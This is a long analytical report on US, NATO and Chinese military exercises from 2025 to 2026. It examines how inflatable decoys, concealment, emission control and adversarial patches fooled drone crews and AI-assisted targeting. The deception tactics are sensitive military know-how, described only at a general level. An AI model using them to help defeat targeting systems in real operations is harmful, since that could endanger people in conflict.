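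The electronic warfare trials were more relevant to deception against AI-enabled sensing. Specialists detected an unfamiliar signal and sent the data to a team that writes software for jammers and receivers. Within a few days the team had enabled several systems to classify it automatically, according to DefenseScoop's *Army evaluates several evolving electronic warfare concepts at Project Convergence* (2025). Previously this could take several months.

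That is a real improvement against an enemy with new radios, but a decoy imitates a signal already in the library, such as that of a battalion headquarters. The system would easily classify a good copy as the real thing. To expose the decoy, it would need other evidence, such as a picture of the site or a record of how the transmitter had moved. DefenseScoop reports no trial with false signals.

Soldiers also experimented with small drones at Capstone 5, but it's unclear whether any of them recognized targets on their own. In August 2025, Army researchers were still aiming to add aided target recognition to such drones (Lafontaine, 2025, *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*).

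### The enemy at Capstone 6

Capstone 6, held from July 20 to 29, 2026, put a whole division against an opposing force. It had about 10,000 participants, including more than 8,500 from the 4th Infantry Division as well as British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand troops, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. Brig. Karen Peek, who commanded a British brigade there, said that a trained enemy able to act freely made the event more demanding than a scripted simulation.

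The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment supplied the enemy soldiers and vehicles in the desert, and a simulation team of more than 100 people from sites across the country added simulated enemy units. The team used a system run by the Pentagon's Joint Staff that connects troops in the field, people in simulators and computer-generated forces. Borgeson writes that the team worked closely with the regiment and Army intelligence staff to coordinate the live and simulated enemies. The team also played friendly forces, including the division's neighbors and the corps above it.

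The opposing force also used live jamming. Soldiers told DefenseScoop that enemy jammers disrupted the video from their drones until they flew the drones higher (*More reach, more to carry, more to learn*, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News reports that a larger drone, the Shadow, stayed connected when the regiment tried to disrupt its frequencies. Heat caused at least as much trouble as jamming. Some drones overheated, and soldiers cooled hot equipment with T-shirts dipped in ice.

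The simulation of electronic warfare was less complete. Timm, the simulation director, hoped to have a fuller model of non-kinetic effects by the next experiment, but it was still in development. His team and the Army's cyber specialists are working on simulations of networks that an enemy has weakened or cut. They have to add each model slowly and check that it doesn't interact with the others in unintended ways.

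A fuller model would make simulated attacks on the network more realistic, but it might still leave out deception. Programmers can simulate jamming by blocking or delaying messages, but to simulate a decoy they would also have to decide how often it would fool each sensor, algorithm and analyst. If they guessed those rates, the results would simply reflect their assumptions.

### What the assessors recorded

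More than 100 assessors worked in the field at Capstone 6. Borgeson writes that they collected figures and observations and passed them to an analysis group called the Table of Knowledge. The group then advised on how technically ready each product was for the Army to buy.

The Army Test and Evaluation Command, which conducts independent tests, focused on the division's new command network. Its evaluators combined soldiers' comments with data from the systems. If a soldier complained about a faulty application, they checked the logs for the cause. Other observers wrote down practical lessons, such as how many batteries a drone team could carry uphill.

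In *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6*, Lee (2026) reports that one officer at the event said it let the Army measure how quickly data moved across the network and how much this helped commanders coordinate their forces. These are reasonable things to measure when buying a network, but to learn whether it was carrying false targets, the assessors would also need to compare each report with a record of what was actually there. Borgeson mentions that the opposing force used advanced instrumentation, so the Army may have recorded where many of the regiment's vehicles were. The published descriptions do not mention such a comparison.

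Soldiers did much of the target recognition themselves. A DefenseScoop reporter who spent four days at Fort Irwin found that identification depended on what the drone operator could see in ordinary or thermal video. Some drones could follow a target automatically, but soldiers decided what it was and whether to strike it. An infantryman who flew a Bolt-M, an attack drone made by Anduril, wanted a better camera for judging targets. Anduril said the drone was connected to the new command network, but none of the soldiers the reporter interviewed could confirm that their drones were.

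An inflatable tank would therefore have tested a soldier's ability to spot a decoy in these drones' footage more than an algorithm's. The reporter mentions one improvised protection against drones, the sunshades that a platoon put over its Bradley fighting vehicles. The platoon belonged to the visiting division, so it was protecting itself from the regiment's drones. No one reported how well the sunshades worked or whether those drones used AI.

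Friendly forces also tested Hammer of the Gods, an electronic warfare device that disrupts satellite navigation, off the California coast. *Project Convergence Capstone 6 experiments with Hammer of the Gods* (Paw, 2026) describes the test, which was the device's first at sea. The device could make an enemy's weapons less accurate, but it does not create false targets, and Paw does not describe any use of it against recognition software.

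No public results are known from Capstone 5 or Capstone 6 on the use of decoys, camouflage or emission control against the AI. These methods may still have been tried. The regiment could choose its own tactics at Capstone 6, and a force that searches for headquarters by their signals is unlikely to have ignored its own signals. The Army also has good reason not to publicize any deception that worked.

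Senior leaders called the event a success on the day it ended. In August 2026, the Test and Evaluation Command told DefenseScoop that it was still working on its results for the network and had none to share yet. By September 21, the Army was giving III Armored Corps a basic version of the network, according to *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026).

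## Physical decoys, concealment and drones in exercises at Hohenfels and in Estonia

At Fort Polk, cheap circuit boards drew Geronimo's artillery because it fired at radio signals without sending anyone to look. In early 2025, a visiting brigade also fooled the opposing force at Hohenfels, the Army's combat training center in Bavaria, even though that force checked its targets visually before firing.

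### Inflatable guns and false signals

The 3rd Brigade of the 10th Mountain Division was one of three brigades trying out new equipment for the Army. It fought at Hohenfels in the exercise Combined Resolve 25-1, which ran from January 17 to February 15, 2025, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *The Character of War is Changing* (2025). Its commander, Col. Josh Glonek, later described the deception in a Defense One interview that TWZ reported.

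The brigade hid its real artillery well and set up inflatable guns some distance away, next to transmitters that sent out a signal the opposing force was known to be listening for. When the opposing force picked up the signal, it sent a drone or a scout on foot to check, and the observer wrongly confirmed that artillery was there. The opposing force fired at the decoys on three occasions. The brigade had radars ready to trace the fire to its source and then "destroyed" the opposing force's guns with simulated return fire.

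In this case the visiting brigade deceived the opposing force, as at Fort Polk. Glonek mentioned only signal detection, drones and scouts, and no published account reports that AI recognized the inflatable guns, so the three engagements are evidence about how people judge a target.

The opposing force checked the signal against a second kind of evidence, but the brigade had staged both, as Dolan recommends for a false command post. If the real guns gave off no such signal, every search that began with it led to a decoy, and the deception then depended on the observer not noticing that the gun was inflatable.

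Glonek did not say how many of the three confirmations came from drones and how many from scouts. This matters because an inflatable that looks right from a few hundred meters up might not fool a soldier with binoculars at the edge of the field. He also gave no details of the inflatables, so it isn't clear whether they had heaters or could have fooled any sensor other than an ordinary camera.

The three engagements of decoys are hard to interpret without knowing how often the opposing force fired at artillery. If it fired six such missions, half went to decoys, but if it fired 60, only one in 20 did. Glonek didn't give that total, the number of decoys, or the number of times an observer looked at one and rejected it. Still, the opposing force fired at decoys a second and a third time, so either it hadn't discovered the trick after the first, or it thought a possible gun was worth the risk.

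The evidence for the counterattack is weaker than the evidence for the deception. Exercises of this kind use simulated artillery fire, so there were presumably no shells for a radar to track. The exercise staff or a computer would have had to tell the brigade what its radar would have detected, and the result would depend on how favorable that information was to the brigade.

The same deception could have worked on Glonek's brigade. It arrived with more than 150 drones, and he said drones called and observed 90% of the fire missions it directed. In the U.S. Army's *The character of war is changing* (2025), he said his brigade was using more drones than any other training center had seen. He did not mention any decoys on the opposing side.

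### Troops in the open in Estonia

Three months later, Ukrainian drone crews played part of the enemy in Hedgehog 2025, an Estonian exercise with more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries. *Ukraine’s Drone Warfare Shows Two Battalions Could Be Wiped Out* (Litnarovych, 2026) summarizes the best-known account, from *The Wall Street Journal*. In that account, a team of about ten people mock-destroyed 17 armored vehicles and carried out 30 simulated strikes in roughly half a day.

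The team used Delta, a Ukrainian system that does some of the same work as the Maven Smart System. Delta gathers intelligence as it arrives, analyzes it with AI, identifies targets and coordinates strikes. Its users can strike a target within minutes of spotting it. Hedgehog is the only one of the exercises in Germany and Estonia in which the attackers are publicly reported to have used AI in their targeting chain. Litnarovych does not report how many of the 17 vehicles the software recognized and how many a person spotted on a screen.

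The troops were also easy to find. One participant said the NATO battle group was "just walking around, not using any kind of disguise", and that it placed its tents and armored vehicles just as carelessly. Almost any competent observer or algorithm could have found vehicles like these, so the losses are weak evidence of how good either is.

Aivar Hanniotti, an Estonian who led another of the opposing units, drew a stronger conclusion. His unit flew more than 30 drones over less than four square miles, or about three per square kilometer. "There was no possibility to hide," he said. He may be right about that density of drones, but the exercise could not test his claim because the troops had not tried to hide.

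Poor communication on the NATO side probably also contributed. In Euromaidan Press' *Four Ukrainian combat veterans sent to NATO drills*, members of Nemesis, a Ukrainian drone unit, said they faced officers who worked from paper maps. Nemesis sent only four veterans, who improvised most of their methods. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Operators Crushed NATO Troops During Exercises* reports that the other Ukrainians included crews from the Rarog brigade, who flew small attack drones.

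### Nemesis against an American armored brigade

Nemesis, by then a regiment, joined the opposing force at Hohenfels in spring 2026 for Combined Resolve 26-07. This time the other side tried to hide, but mostly after taking heavy losses.

The visiting unit was the 3rd Armored Brigade Combat Team of the 1st Cavalry Division, from Fort Hood, Texas, which made up most of a force of about 3,500 Americans. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August that the Ukrainians had "eliminated" the brigade. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drones crushed a US armored brigade in a war game* (2026), which relays the story, heavy vehicles threw up dust as they advanced, and reconnaissance drones detected it immediately. Other drones then dropped simulated explosives on the vehicles or flew straight at them. A US official told the *Journal* that the brigade lost vehicles so quickly that organizers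 had to bring them back as fresh units to keep the exercise going.

None of these drones carried live explosives. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drones disabled US armor brigade in simulated warfare* (2026) explains that an observer decided whether a drone had made a kill, usually after it had hovered over the vehicle long enough. *Ukrainian drones conditionally "destroyed" a US brigade during exercises in Germany* (2026) describes a looser rule, under which a drone only had to hover over a vehicle or approach it before the observer ruled. Under either rule, a kill shows that the crew found and reached a vehicle but not that a real warhead would have stopped a tank, so the kills are better evidence about concealment than about armor.

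In Task & Purpose's *My unit took on Ukraine’s ‘Nemesis’ drone hunters. Here’s what really happened* (2026), Capt. Allan Watson, who commanded one of the brigade's companies, disputed the newspaper's account. He agreed that his company had lost tanks, Bradley fighting vehicles and some of their crews, but said the story left out how his soldiers adapted.

Watson's company could not hide at the start because the training area, about 14 by 27 kilometers, had a single gate, and Nemesis drones were already overhead when his column drove through it. His first task was to prepare a defense, and for several days his soldiers dug positions while drones searched for them. Some drones sounded like helicopters, while others were so small that soldiers noticed them only as they buzzed past among the trees.

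Within hours, he writes, the company spread out its vehicles and soldiers and pushed Bradleys deep into the trees, at the risk of getting them stuck. Soldiers began to think about what their positions looked like from above. Watson expected Nemesis to watch the small roads and trails that armored units at Hohenfels normally use, so he sent his platoons through steep gullies and across 40-degree slopes instead.

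The enemy still found the vehicles, but Watson argues that it also needed soldiers on the ground, because only soldiers could exploit what a drone had seen. If he is right, the trees and gullies reduced the drones' advantage. But he gives no figures for how many vehicles the drones found before and after the changes, and a company commander under attack cannot always tell whether a drone or a scout revealed his position.

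The newspaper's story and Watson's reply are more compatible than his complaint suggests. A column raising dust on a dry track is much easier to see from the air than a Bradley creeping up a wooded gully on soft ground. Some US officers told the *Journal* that drones dominate in Ukraine only because the front barely moves, and that tanks would be useful again to armies able to maneuver. But at Hohenfels, the choice of route seems to have mattered more than whether the vehicles were moving.

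The accounts differ more on equipment. Watson says his unit lacked the counter-drone systems it would have wanted and was not one of the brigades the Army had chosen to receive new technology. Meduza's *WSJ* (2026), summarizing the newspaper, reports that the attackers had standard electronic warfare and counter-drone systems. Both could be true, since a brigade can have the standard equipment without every company getting enough of it, and that equipment may not stop Nemesis.

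### The brigade's own figures

Col. Michael Ziegelhofer, who commanded the losing brigade in Combined Resolve 26-07, and six of his officers described the exercise in *Military Review*, an Army journal. News outlets summarized their article in October 2026. The brigade lost about 70% of its people and equipment in the first 72 hours, according to the Greek journalist Δημητράτος (2026). Its losses fell over the next seven days. The ten-day exercise had more than 750 recorded engagements.

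This figure is more believable than most claims from training centers because officers have little reason to exaggerate their own defeat. It works out to about a third of the surviving force each day. It is less clear what was counted, because organizers were returning destroyed vehicles to the fight. If a force of 100 vehicles recorded 70 losses, and 30 of those were returned vehicles being hit again, the drones would have found only 40 different vehicles.

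Many of the brigade's changes were basic soldiering, such as taking cover, hiding, spreading out and moving tactically. The brigade also arranged its jammers to protect areas up to two kilometers in radius. Soldiers reduced the brigade's own transmissions by using their radios less, disconnecting from the Starshield satellite network and turning off Blue Force Tracker, which reports the positions of friendly vehicles by satellite.

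These last steps had a drawback, since a commander who turns off the tracker can no longer see all of his vehicles on a map. They also suggest that advice on emissions can go out of date quickly. At Fort Irwin in 2024, Armstrong's headquarters switched to Starlink, the commercial network that Starshield is based on, and believed it had stayed hidden, but two years later another armored brigade decided it was safer to disconnect.

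The losses could also have fallen for reasons other than hiding. According to Watson, his unit went on the offensive on the sixth day, and Nemesis worked alongside the Americans during the second half of the exercise, so the brigade was no longer hiding from the crews who had done it so much damage. The U.S. Army's *Eerie Company* (2026) shows the resident opposing force's own drone reconnaissance company flying in the same exercise, so the brigade still faced drones, but from soldiers who had not spent years hunting vehicles in a war.

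The brigade also received help from an American battalion that specialized in drones. 中华网's *被乌军无人机摧毁整个装甲旅 美骑兵师反思* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, says that the brigade later broke through the opposing force's defenses in two places at once, after adding these drone crews and new ways of countering drones. That is a real recovery from a 70% loss, but it followed better concealment, more jamming, fewer transmissions, extra drones and the enemy's best crews changing sides. Neither summary gives the later loss rate or separates the effects of these changes.

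Watson writes that his soldiers also escaped the drones by threatening the people flying them. When they maneuvered against the Nemesis crews, "the skies cleared up", though he does not say on which day. A crew that has to pack up and run cannot watch its screen, so this can work even when the soldiers' camouflage is poor.

### Inflatable vehicles at Saber Junction 26

Neither Watson nor the summaries of the brigade's article mention decoys. The opposing force at Hohenfels used some a few months later, in Saber Junction 26 (August and September 2026), against the 173rd Airborne Brigade, which is based in Italy. DroneXL (2026), drawing on a report in *Stars and Stripes*, describes inflatable vehicles that the opposing force placed to occupy the brigade's reconnaissance drones.

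This arrangement would matter most for judging a targeting system, because the resident opposing force was trying to deceive the unit being tested. Nobody has publicly reported whether the deception worked. The journalists saw the inflatable decoys in an equipment display on the eve of the exercise, so it isn't certain how many the opposing force used or where it put them.

The exercise attracted attention mainly for its number of drones. "We have 1,900 autonomous systems in this rotation," said Brig. Gen. Terry Tillis, who leads the Army's training command in Germany. DroneXL attributes all of them to the opposing force, but Tillis may have been counting both sides' systems. He told White that a rotation at Hohenfels a year earlier had only about 400 drones, partly because German rules restricted the airspace and partly because units arrived without drones they knew how to use. More than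 1,000 of the 1,900 were "consumable", meaning soldiers expect to use them up.

The word "autonomous" overstates what this fleet could do. It included the Neros Archer, which a pilot steers through the drone's own camera, and small quadcopters for observing targets or dropping munitions. One of the opposing force's surveillance drones is called Vector AI, but DroneXL doesn't report that it recognized targets by itself, and the inflatables were meant to fool the other side's drones anyway.

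The 173rd relied heavily on what its drones saw. In ABC News' *Ukrainians embed with US forces during drills* (2026), an Associated Press report, the Army's chief technology officer said that roughly half of the brigade's engagements with opposing troops began with a drone making contact. About a dozen Ukrainians took part in the exercise, some of them advising the brigade's soldiers. Decoys could have influenced many of the drone encounters, but the figure does not measure their effect. For example, it would leave out a flight in which a drone circled an inflatable truck for ten minutes and then returned, because no engagement with opposing troops took place.

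To find out whether the inflatables distracted the drone crews, the organizers would need to know how long each crew spent watching them. A drone that can fly for 30 minutes and spends ten of them over an inflatable loses a third of its flight, even if the crew eventually recognizes the decoy and nobody fires. The brigade would make no false report, so its precision would not suffer, but it would have less time to find the real vehicles.

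The opposing force also had jammers, handheld drone guns and a tracking radar to use against the drones. During the previous year's exercise, moisture in the air caused sensor faults and shortened battery life, and units had to rely more on soldiers on the ground, according to DVIDS's *Training For Tomorrow's Fight* (2025). If the 173rd missed a real vehicle, the cause could have been an inflatable decoy, a jammer or fog.

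### Hiding from crews and hiding from software

The four exercises tested very different things, and only two of them included decoys.

| Exercise | Who tried to hide or deceive | Who did the recognizing | What observers or participants counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined Resolve 25-1, early 2025 | Visiting brigade, with inflatable guns and transmitters | Drone crews and scouts; no AI reported | Three occasions when the opposing force fired at decoys |
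| Hedgehog, May 2025 | Almost nobody in the battle group described | Ukrainian crews using Delta, which includes AI | 17 armored vehicles and 30 strikes in half a day |
| Combined Resolve 26-07, spring 2026 | Visiting brigade, with concealment, dispersal and less radio use | Drone crews and scouts; no AI reported | About 70% losses in 72 hours, then fewer |
| Saber Junction 26, August to September 2026 | Opposing force, with inflatable vehicles | Visiting brigade's drone crews; no AI reported | No published count for the decoys |

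Hedgehog and the 2026 Combined Resolve provide reasonable evidence that troops who do nothing to hide will lose their vehicles quickly once drones are overhead. They provide weaker evidence that hiding helps, because the best drone crews changed sides while the American brigade was improving. The inflatable guns are the clearest success, but the brigade also used a false signal and hid the real guns well, so inflatables alone might have drawn no fire.

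Some of these lessons should apply almost unchanged to recognition software. A Bradley at the bottom of a wooded gully does not appear in the drone's video, so neither a person nor a program can recognize it. A vehicle that stays off the radio has no transmissions to draw a drone toward it, whether a person or a program is watching the video. Chasing away the drone's crew should also still work, unless the drone can search and report without one.

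It is harder to predict whether software would detect vehicles that are only partly hidden. A tired soldier might overlook a wheel showing under a net, the sort of detail that the 101st Airborne Division's commander said Shrike could pick out. Software can also search the video from every drone at once, while a crew watches one screen. But the detector that Stein and colleagues tested did worst on vehicles under branches and foliage, and Watson's Bradleys used real trees for concealment.

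Experienced people also use clues other than the vehicle itself. A Nemesis operator who sees a plume of dust knows that something heavy is moving beneath it, and one who sees tracks leading into a wood will look for where they end. A model trained only to detect vehicles would miss both clues. Developers could train a model on dust and tracks, but the results at Hohenfels don't show that any existing system would have found as many vehicles as Nemesis did.

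The same habit can help an observer spot a decoy. A gun that has fired for several days should have tracks around it and someone bringing it ammunition. An observer who expects these things may suspect an inflatable standing alone, though the opposing force's observers evidently did not in 2025. A recognition model that examines only the object doesn't use these cues. It might classify the inflatable as a gun because the outline is right, or fail to because the surface looks unlike the real guns in its training photographs, and only a test would show which.

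The false signal might affect a recognition model less than a person. An observer who knows a transmitter is nearby expects to see a gun, whereas a model that receives only the picture gives the same answer whether or not anyone has detected a signal. But that advantage could disappear once an analyst sees the model's answer and the signal on the same map.

Inflatables meant to waste a crew's attention would also work differently against software, which can examine an inflatable truck without neglecting the next field. The extra work falls on the analysts who check the software's reports. With enough inflatables, the analysts could run out of time to check reports while the drones were still able to search.

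People and software would also recover from the trick at different speeds. Once a commander learns about the inflatable guns, he can warn his drone crews by radio the same day, and they can start looking for tracks and ammunition. Developers would need to get pictures of the inflatables and retrain the model, which could keep making the same mistake until then. They could then send the updated model to every drone that uses it.

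## Chinese reports of decoys defeating AI-assisted targeting

At Fort Polk and Hohenfels, decoys fooled soldiers who were reading signals or watching drone video. Two American writers have reported that decoys also fooled AI-assisted targeting in an exercise at Zhurihe in Inner Mongolia, the Chinese army's main training base.

### A night battle at Zhurihe

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls its mock enemy Blue and its own side Red, after the Red Army from which it descends. The Zhurihe training base has a permanent Blue force, and other units take turns fighting it as Red, according to Tearline's *Infrastructure Developments for Training China's Army*. A US Army report, *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026), likens the base to Fort Irwin and its Blue force to an American combined arms brigade.

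Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes the battle. Blue's artillery fired on Red's guns in the dark, and plumes rose from batteries that Blue seemed to have destroyed. As Blue began to move to avoid return fire, the exercise staff stopped the fight and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units. The Red commander explained afterwards that his decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops, had tricked Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting. Blue's shots had then revealed where its own guns were. Inflatable guns exposed the opposing force's artillery at Hohenfels in much the same way.

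In both cases a visiting unit deceived the opposing force. If the Zhurihe battle tested any AI, it was the mock enemy's.

Blue's losses are a poor measure of how well the decoys worked. Firing can reveal a gun's position whether the target is real or a decoy, so Blue might have lost just as many guns in a strike that also destroyed half of Red's artillery. Defense One does not report how many of Blue's fire missions went to decoys, or how many fire units Blue had. Units at Zhurihe maneuver at battalion level, so Blue may have had only a few. If it had three batteries, losing two would be a loss of more than half.

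In the dark, an ordinary camera would have shown Blue very little, so Blue probably relied on thermal images, radar or intercepted signals. This suggests that the decoys did more than look like guns. They may have produced heat or radio traffic, but Defense One does not explain how they worked.

### Who said that AI was involved

Singer and Graham (2025) published the article on November 26, 2025. They do not date the exercise, identify either unit, name the Red commander or cite a Chinese publication for the story. They quote only the words "professional stand-ins" from the commander, and they say in their own words that Blue used AI. New America, the think tank where Peter W. Singer is a strategist, also presents the article on its website, but this is not a second source.

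The account cannot be publicly traced past the two writers' article. They probably worked from a Chinese report, since they quote the commander and draw on *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, elsewhere in the article. That report might have described the AI in detail or only mentioned an "intelligent" system. That label would mean little in Chinese military writing. Bresnick (2024) notes in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that Chinese definitions of "intelligentization", the official term for bringing AI into warfare, are deliberately vague.

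Blue plausibly had some AI. Bresnick cites earlier research from the same center which found that the PLA was acquiring AI for target recognition, among other uses. But "AI-assisted targeting" covers several jobs. The software might have picked out the guns in thermal images, in which case the decoys fooled a recognition model. If it instead matched Blue's guns to targets that soldiers had already identified, as FIRESTORM did at Yuma, the soldiers made the mistake and the software only helped them act on it.

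The Blue force simulates US and NATO commands, according to Wang in *China's PLA commanders come out in force as troops chase perfect response*, so its AI targeting system may have been a Chinese imitation of an American one. Fooling an imitation shows how the real system would behave only if both make the same mistakes, and the PLA has no obvious way to check that against Maven.

### The Chinese idea of fighting an opponent's AI

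The Zhurihe story fits a concept that Chinese military writers have promoted, called "counter-AI warfare". In May 2025 an article in *PLA Daily* argued for simultaneous attacks on three parts of an opponent's AI, which Defense One lists as data, algorithms and computing power. This was very likely the May 20 article by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie summarized in *PLA Watch #5* (Morris, Gao and Wei, 2025), a newsletter on Chinese military writing.

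Decoys and altered signatures are part of the attack on data. Defense One describes coatings and emitters that make one type of vehicle look like another on radar, in thermal images and to the eye, and even copy the other's engine vibration. This equipment can make a missile launcher pass for a supply truck, or the reverse.

The same heading also covers inserting corrupted examples into an opponent's data. This requires access to the opponent's files or the sources that feed them, perhaps years before a battle, whereas a decoy only has to be seen. The concern about bad data predates 2025. PLA Daily (2020) had warned that military algorithms built on large amounts of data were still fragile when someone poisoned that data.

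Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), who work at a state rocket institute in Beijing, built an image classifier and designed patches to make it give a specific wrong answer they had chosen, which is harder than causing just any mistake. *Adversarial Patch Attack Based Camouflage And Deception Method* reports that the method was effective. But the researchers attacked their own classifier, whereas an army would have to fool an opponent's model that it had never been able to examine.

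Most of the equipment on sale is more conventional. Defense One lists Chinese companies that offer multispectral camouflage, signature simulators and full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. These products could mislead a human analyst as easily as an algorithm. The multispectral camouflage may cause the most trouble for software, since Stein and colleagues found that artificial training images helped their detector least against covers of that kind. The companies' advertisements are evidence that the equipment is available, but not of how well it works.

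It is less certain how far the PLA has adopted the concept. Singer and Graham write that the PLA "defines the adversary's AI as a target set", which sounds like settled policy. Morris and colleagues describe the May article more cautiously, as a call to develop strategies against AI. Bresnick wrote in 2024 that the PLA had not released official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare. A newspaper article by two military writers may reflect senior leaders' thinking or be an attempt to influence it.

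### Drills with real and fake targets

Chinese units also practice identifying decoys. Defense One reports that in August 2023 an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, and its pilots had to tell them apart. Defense One does not report how many decoys the pilots identified or whether any software helped them.

Army air defense crews faced a similar problem in the summer of 2026. China Military Online's *Air Defense Troops in Live-fire Drill* (2026) describes a night exercise in the Gobi Desert that mixed real and decoy targets under heavy jamming, with faint signals. It does not mention AI or report how many missiles the crews fired at decoys.

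Defense One cites a 2024 Chinese study that proposes a way for software on underwater drones to recognize and ignore acoustic decoys when the drones attack a ship. The study offers a framework, so it isn't evidence that any weapon has done this in an exercise.

### Warnings about trusting the machine

If decoys did fool Blue's AI, an officer who doubted the targets could still have stopped the strike. In April 2025, *PLA Daily* warned that commanders could become dependent on technology and amplify biases in its training data. According to Defense One, the newspaper proposed adding deception to simulations and holding war games in which officers practice spotting and overruling bad advice. Later commentary proposed that instructors record when an officer overrides a wrong algorithm and ask why.

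Such records would be more useful than most public accounts of exercises, because they would distinguish the algorithm's mistakes from the officer's. The instructors would also need to record when officers rejected correct advice, as the West Point cadets often did. A war game that rewards officers only for catching errors could teach them to reject real targets too.

Other articles in *PLA Daily* describe too little trust as well as too much. Morris and colleagues summarize one from May 2025 about a missile brigade, in which some officers relied too heavily on automated systems and would be in trouble if those failed. According to another article that month, many officers still preferred intuition and experience to data. Both accounts could be accurate, since an army can have both kinds of officer, but neither article measured how common they were.

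Bresnick examined 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 in which Chinese specialists discussed obstacles to military AI. Many had misgivings about using AI that was not trustworthy enough, and they also appeared worried about how the PLA collects data and tests its systems. If Blue's software had these weaknesses, cheap decoys that would not have fooled a better system might have fooled it. However, the software at Zhurihe may have been newer than the systems these articles discussed.

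### How free the exercises are

A decoy's success is stronger evidence if the other side was free to search, check what it found and hold its fire. *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* reports that Chinese training became much more realistic after the Central Military Commission issued new guidance in 2014. It also says the air force is moving from scripted scenarios to free air combat, which implies that the change is not complete. The report does not make the same claim about artillery battles at Zhurihe.

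Zhurihe's organizers have intervened heavily in the past. Popular Science's *Stride 2015* (2015) reports that they gave the Blue force the visiting units' locations, airstrikes and the occasional simulated nuclear strike. If they still shared locations during the decoy battle, Blue needed its sensors and AI less than the story suggests. In that case, the organizers might have had to withhold the real positions, or even pass on false ones, for the deception to succeed. If they had stopped sharing locations by then, Blue's mistake would be better evidence of how well its own targeting worked.

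The help for Blue made the exercises hard for visiting brigades. Only one beat Blue in the 2014 series, and it took 50% casualties. A Red victory through deception would therefore have been a notable achievement and an attractive story for a military newspaper.

Organizers also want Blue to be a useful opponent, which does not always mean winning. Xinmin Evening News (2025) reports that a newly formed Blue battalion entered its first exercise in 2018 under pressure not to lose. One crew kept its camouflaged vehicle hidden while Red attacked the rest of the battalion, then ambushed several Red vehicles. The directors later criticized the whole battalion for poor tactics and for failing to test the visiting Red unit properly. A Blue commander who expects such criticism may fight in the way that teaches Red the intended lesson. If Red is meant to learn how to deceive an enemy that relies on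 AI, the Blue commander has a reason to rely on his AI.

### Why newspapers publish such stories

Chinese state media do publish failures, so a story is not believable just because it embarrasses one side. PLA Daily (2021) describes a gun crew that had always passed its camouflage test using a quick-covering frame designed in its own brigade. Then assessors used infrared images from a drone, and the gun's engine showed through the net. After a month of experiments, the crew found a solution and passed. The article names the squad leader, his company and his battalion, but omits the solution, which is the detail another gun crew would need most. PLA Daily published the story to argue that tests should resemble war.

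China Daily published a similar argument, citing a 2014 drill at Zhurihe in which troops got lost in the dark and tanks drove into ditches. The lesson drawn from that drill was that the army had to cure its "peace disease". Such accounts can be accurate in every detail and still mislead readers about how often something happens. If decoys fail in 19 exercises and succeed spectacularly in the twentieth, an editor looking for a lesson about deception will probably choose the twentieth.

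The PLA also has a history of faking the training itself. Major 高旻生 (2017), a Taiwanese officer who studied the PLA's efforts to make training realistic, described faking as a habitual problem that those efforts were meant to solve. He wrote that the PLA had begun to judge exercises by how units fought as well as by who won. This should reduce the incentive to fake a victory. But the PLA has not fought a war with its new equipment, and Tearline notes that training evaluations stand in for combat experience, so officers still have a strong incentive to get a good evaluation.

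Bresnick warns that Chinese experts may censor themselves and that the state may suppress whole publications. A report of a cheap decoy defeating an important new Chinese system might therefore never appear, while the same event looks harmless if the losing side was playing the Americans in an exercise.

Singer and Graham use the story to argue that the United States could fall behind in deception and should equip its opposing forces with AI-enabled reconnaissance and deception kits. Their advice is sensible whether or not AI made the mistake at Zhurihe, but the story supports it more strongly if AI did.

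Foreign studies of the PLA cannot easily settle the matter, because they often depend on Chinese publications too. RAND (2026) based its assessment of Chinese military AI on the PLA's publications and statements. *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* cites *PLA Daily*, the Xinhua news agency and state television, and does not mention the decoy battle. It also uses satellite images to measure the mock towns where Chinese troops train. Similar images might show decoy guns at Zhurihe, but not whether a person or a program chose to fire at them.

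## Why exercise conditions can overstate or understate AI performance

Organizers at Zhurihe have told the mock enemy where the opposing units were, which would make any targeting AI look better than it was. Most exercises distort the results less openly. Organizers choose the ground, vehicles and rules for reasons such as safety and cost, and each choice can make targets easier or harder for a program to recognize than they would be in war.

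The table lists eight conditions that can make the software look better than it is. All of them have occurred, but their effect on accuracy is mostly inferred.

| Condition | Documented instance | Effect on AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the same vehicles | Shrike scanned the opposing force's parked vehicles at Fort Polk | Inferred |
| Surrogates with the wrong signature | Altered American vehicles at the training centers | Inferred; could go either way |
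| Few or no decoys | Live-fire runs at Yuma and Fort Bragg | Inferred |
| Open desert | Yuma and Fort Irwin | Measured: Maven did worse outside deserts |
| Limited jamming | Incomplete simulation of electronic warfare at Capstone 6 | Inferred |
| Simulated units that arrive as clean data | Capstone 6 | Inferred |
| Engineers repairing software on site | Yuma | Inferred |
| Selective publication | Unified Vision 2001, a US war game | Inferred |

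### Familiar vehicles on open ground

A recognition model does best on pictures that resemble its training pictures. Shrike scanned Geronimo's vehicles in their motor pool and then looked for the same vehicles in the forest, so it may have learned their particular dents, paint and baggage. Finding them under nets would therefore not show whether it could recognize other vehicles of the same type. Nobody has published a score for vehicles it had not scanned. A model can also learn features of the range, as Shaya's did when it identified vehicles from a thin frame of bare ground.

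An American Bradley with a false turret, used as a surrogate in an exercise, may look like a Russian vehicle, but its engine and exhaust still give it a Bradley's heat pattern. C4ISRNET describes an Army plan, due to begin in fiscal 2024, to alter Bradleys so that they copy an enemy vehicle's thermal, electromagnetic and radar signatures as well as its appearance. Until surrogates are that accurate, exercises can overstate the performance of software trained on surrogates and understate the performance of software trained on real enemy vehicles.

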